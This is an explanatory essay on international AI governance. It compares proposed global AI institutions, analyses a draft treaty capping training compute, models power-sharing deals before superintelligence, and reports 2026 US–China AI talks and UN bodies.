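| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help countries apply them, perhaps check compliance | International Atomic Energy Agency | Persuading countries to join; keeping up with AI |
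| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give poorer countries access to advanced AI | Gavi, which supplies vaccines | Useful models may also be dangerous; some countries lack the infrastructure |
| AI Safety Project | Bring researchers together to work on safety | CERN | Getting access to companies' models; taking researchers away from the labs |

Ho and colleagues match each job to the goals it could serve, and none of the four rule-making jobs helps to spread useful technology. A governance organisation could therefore make Nigeria safer without giving a Nigerian hospital any technology to use. A collaborative could supply that technology while leaving OpenAI and DeepSeek free to train whatever they liked.

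Governments could link an agreement to a shared laboratory. Ho and colleagues speculate that access to jointly developed AI might persuade countries to accept the agreement's rules. A treaty that only set limits would offer a country with no frontier lab little beyond protection from mistakes made elsewhere.

We also can't infer who controls a body from what it does. A standards organisation could give every country one vote, or let two countries make all the decisions.

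### A draft treaty against superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until developers could build it safely. The treaty would also stop AI development before it reached AGI that could automate AI research, but people could go on using today's AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned that AI could escape human control.

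The treaty would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ operations. The MAGIC plan for a single global laboratory sets the same limit, but the treaty would exempt no laboratory. Developers would need approval and supervision to train models with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. Smaller projects would need no permission.

The upper limit is low. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, and neither was the strongest model when it was released. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much computing would produce a dangerous model, so they would rather set the limit too low than too high. Members could change it later.

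To enforce the limit, governments would first have to find the chips. Intelligence agencies and police would look for them using sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity consumption, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. Members would also track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because so few companies make them. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inspectors at these sites would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. At first they would need continuing physical access, but tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of the monitoring.

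If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 unmonitored chips would take roughly five years to reach the upper limit and roughly 18 days to pass the lower one. So the rule on chips would make it hard to train a banned model in secret, but a developer could fairly easily train a model that needed approval without asking for it.

Better methods would gradually make both this limit and MAGIC's ineffective. The draft treaty would therefore restrict research too, including work on better algorithms and anything that would make cheating easier to hide. Inspectors would interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers.

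This is probably the hardest part to enforce, because inspectors can't track ideas the way they can count chips. A method that makes a medical model cheaper to train might also help someone build a dangerous one. The restrictions would at least treat researchers more equally than the June order did, since they would depend on a person's work rather than nationality.

Members would stop exporting AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the system. They could also impose sanctions and visa bans on these countries and, if necessary, "disrupt" an attempt to build superintelligence. An attack on another country's data centre could start a war, so it would matter a great deal who decided that disruption was necessary.

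Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under the treaty the world would lose some useful AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, and inspectors might leak secrets. They also see some risk that governments would abuse the powers the treaty gave them, but they think this risk is smaller than on the present course. They accept these drawbacks because they think developers are far from being able to control superintelligence. Many experts, they say, put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%. Someone who thought the chance was one in a million would find the treaty far too strict.

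### One country or two?

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that governed the agreement. Scher and colleagues defend this on the grounds that it reflects who has power over AI. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Any useful agreement therefore needs both countries, and together they have enough influence to bring in nearly everyone else.

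The council could add members. Scher and colleagues expect new members to include states with significant power or particular influence over AI development, which might mean the Netherlands or South Korea. But they want to keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly. Other countries would accept the limits and inspections in return for security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

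For someone in Brazil, this would be better than an American AGI, because no government would have a superintelligence it could use to dominate her country. The racing argument would also be much weaker if the inspections worked. The two leading powers would have to stop too, whereas the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons.

She would still depend on foreign AI. The ban would apply to new training, so American and Chinese companies could keep selling large models they had already built, while a Brazilian company could not train a rival of the same size. Europe would have a similar problem. Seven governments are considering giving their new EFAI laboratory enough computing for about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations a year, which is 140 times the limit for a single training run.

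The treaty also does little for legitimacy. Only a little over a fifth of the world's people live in the United States or China, and Chinese citizens cannot vote their government out. Two rival governments are less likely than one to adopt a policy that harms everybody else, but they might do so if both wanted to keep new competitors out.

The draft gives power to two countries instead of one, though over a ban rather than over AGI. That difference would disappear if they lifted the ban. If the United States and China thought they had solved the safety problem, they could restart development together, and a country that disagreed would have no vote. One remedy would be to let the small council tighten the rules in an emergency, so that it could still act quickly, but require a much larger group of states to relax them.

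### Agreeing to share before anyone has won

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse discuss a different kind of agreement in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper for Forethought. Before rivals know which of them will reach superintelligence first, they could agree to share power. Each would give up its chance of winning everything in return for a guaranteed share.

If five countries are equally likely to win the race to AGI, each can either take a 20% chance of getting all the world's resources and an 80% chance of getting none, or accept a guaranteed 20% share. The average share is the same, but most governments would probably value the first fifth more than the last, because the first might make their people safe and very rich.

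As an illustration, let the value of a share *s* be its square root:

v(s) = √s

A sure 20% is then worth √0.2, or about 0.45. The gamble is worth 0.2 × √1 + 0.8 × √0 = 0.20, less than half as much. Nobody knows whether governments value power this way. The square root is just a simple function in which each extra amount of power is worth less than the one before.

Under the same function, a country whose chance of winning is *p* should accept any sure share larger than *p*²:

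| Chance of winning everything | Smallest sure share worth accepting |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1% |
| 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 36% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 90% | 81% |

A deal can be possible even when one country is well ahead. If one country has a 60% chance of winning and four others have 10% each, their minimum demands add up to only 40%, and they can bargain over the rest. But overconfidence can make a deal impossible. If the United States and China each believe they have an 80% chance of winning, each will want at least 64%, and their demands will add up to at least 128%.

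Whether a government prefers the sure share or the gamble depends on what it wants. If it values each extra percentage point equally, both are worth 0.20. A leader who cares mainly about dominating everyone else might prefer the gamble. The danger of a race makes sharing more attractive to almost any government. If there is a 10% chance that the race destroys everything, the gamble is worth only 0.18 to a government that values each point equally.

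The deal also favours countries that have a chance of winning. Malawi has almost no chance, so its calculated minimum demand is roughly zero, and the stronger countries would have no selfish reason to offer it more. An agreement between the United States and China to split the gains from superintelligence might prevent a war but still leave other countries with nothing.

### Why would the winner keep its promise?

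Signing the agreement is sensible before the race, but the winner will be tempted to break it. Before the race, the deal is worth 0.45 to each of the five countries, and the gamble is worth 0.20. Afterwards, the winner gets 0.45 if it keeps its promise and 1 if it breaks it.

The losers would need a way to punish the winner. If successful punishment would leave the winner with nothing, the winner would keep its promise, on these numbers, only if it thought the punishment had more than about a 55% chance of working. Today, nuclear weapons or control of chip supplies might provide such a threat. After an intelligence explosion, the winner might be able to disarm its rivals or do without their chips.

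Governments could try to make the deal harder to break by sharing control of the hardware, or by training the AI to respect the agreement. Either safeguard would have to be in place before any country won the race, and each country would have to let its rivals check that it was real. The partners in MacAskill's US-led project would face much the same problem, but with an ally rather than an enemy.

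Countries would do best to sign before they know who will win. A leader whose chance of winning rises from 60% to 90% will want an 81% share instead of 36%. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates cooperation. The close race makes each side reluctant to stop, but it is also a reason to consider sharing, because neither side can be sure of winning.

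### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

Some of the pressure for an agreement has come from inside the labs. Employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. In September 2026 Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators in the labs, industry coordination, and global cooperation. Later that month he and Sam Altman briefed the UN Security Council. In November Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, also warned about losing control of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

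The United States and China had already held their first dialogue on AI, during a round of trade negotiations in the United States, China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the dialogue. When President Xi visited Washington that week, the two governments agreed to continue it and set up a channel for AI incidents.

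The official statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, where Beijing wrote "AI". The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is therefore about AI in general. Apart from the incident channel, both statements commit the governments only to exchange views on risks and benefits, and neither mentions a limit on what anyone may build.

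The incident channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing might think it was under attack. Officials would first have to agree on what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would also need a domestic system requiring its companies to report serious incidents. Without those reports, officials might have no information to share.

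Chinese negotiators apparently want more than a telephone line. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, said the two sides could use the next round of talks to define a "major risk", agree on deadlines for reporting incidents, and decide what should happen to a side that failed to report one. It also called for more countries to have a voice.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but his words leave the scope unclear. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he spoke of human involvement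 in "any military decisions" but ruled out autonomy only for "major military actions". A drone strike on one lorry might fall under the first phrase but not the second.

VOA notes that the understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would check compliance. Checking would be very hard, because an outside inspector can't easily tell whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or approved it without thinking.

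The governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Bessent had said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. Confirmation that the meeting went ahead is hard to find, as are reports of its outcome. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

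None of this has slowed the competition. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says he thinks Trump is more willing to permit talks because he is confident that the United States is ahead. That confidence would also make Trump less willing to share AGI. Chan considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

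### A decision, a hearing or neither

Most other countries have no part in these talks, but they can discuss AI at the United Nations. In 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments and others. The panel, which resembles the Commission on Frontier AI that Ho and colleagues describe, can assess the evidence but cannot tell governments or companies what to do.

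| Step | What it gives countries other than the United States and China |
|---|---|
| Employees' letter and Amodei's essay | Neither a decision nor a hearing |
| Security Council briefing | A hearing, for the council's members |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Neither |
| Shenzhen understanding on military AI | Neither |
| UN scientific panel | A hearing at most, since its experts do not represent governments |
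| UN Global Dialogue | A hearing |
| Draft superintelligence treaty, if adopted | A choice about joining, under pressure; a decision only for states that gain a council seat |

The Security Council could in principle go further, because it can pass resolutions that bind every UN member. But the United States and China each have a veto there, so either could block a limit on AGI even if every other member of the council voted for it.

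Beijing says it wants the UN to have a central role in AI governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. That would give more countries a say and also suit China, which is behind in AI and has a veto in the Security Council. VOA quotes Trump as saying that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". For now, his position rules out a UN body with power over American labs.

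Other countries may have more influence if the United States and China ever want a serious treaty. The two can run a hotline by themselves, but they would struggle to track every new AI chip without help from Taiwan and the Netherlands, whose governments could ask for seats on the council in return. Malawi has no chip industry and would have to hope that a council member represented its interests.
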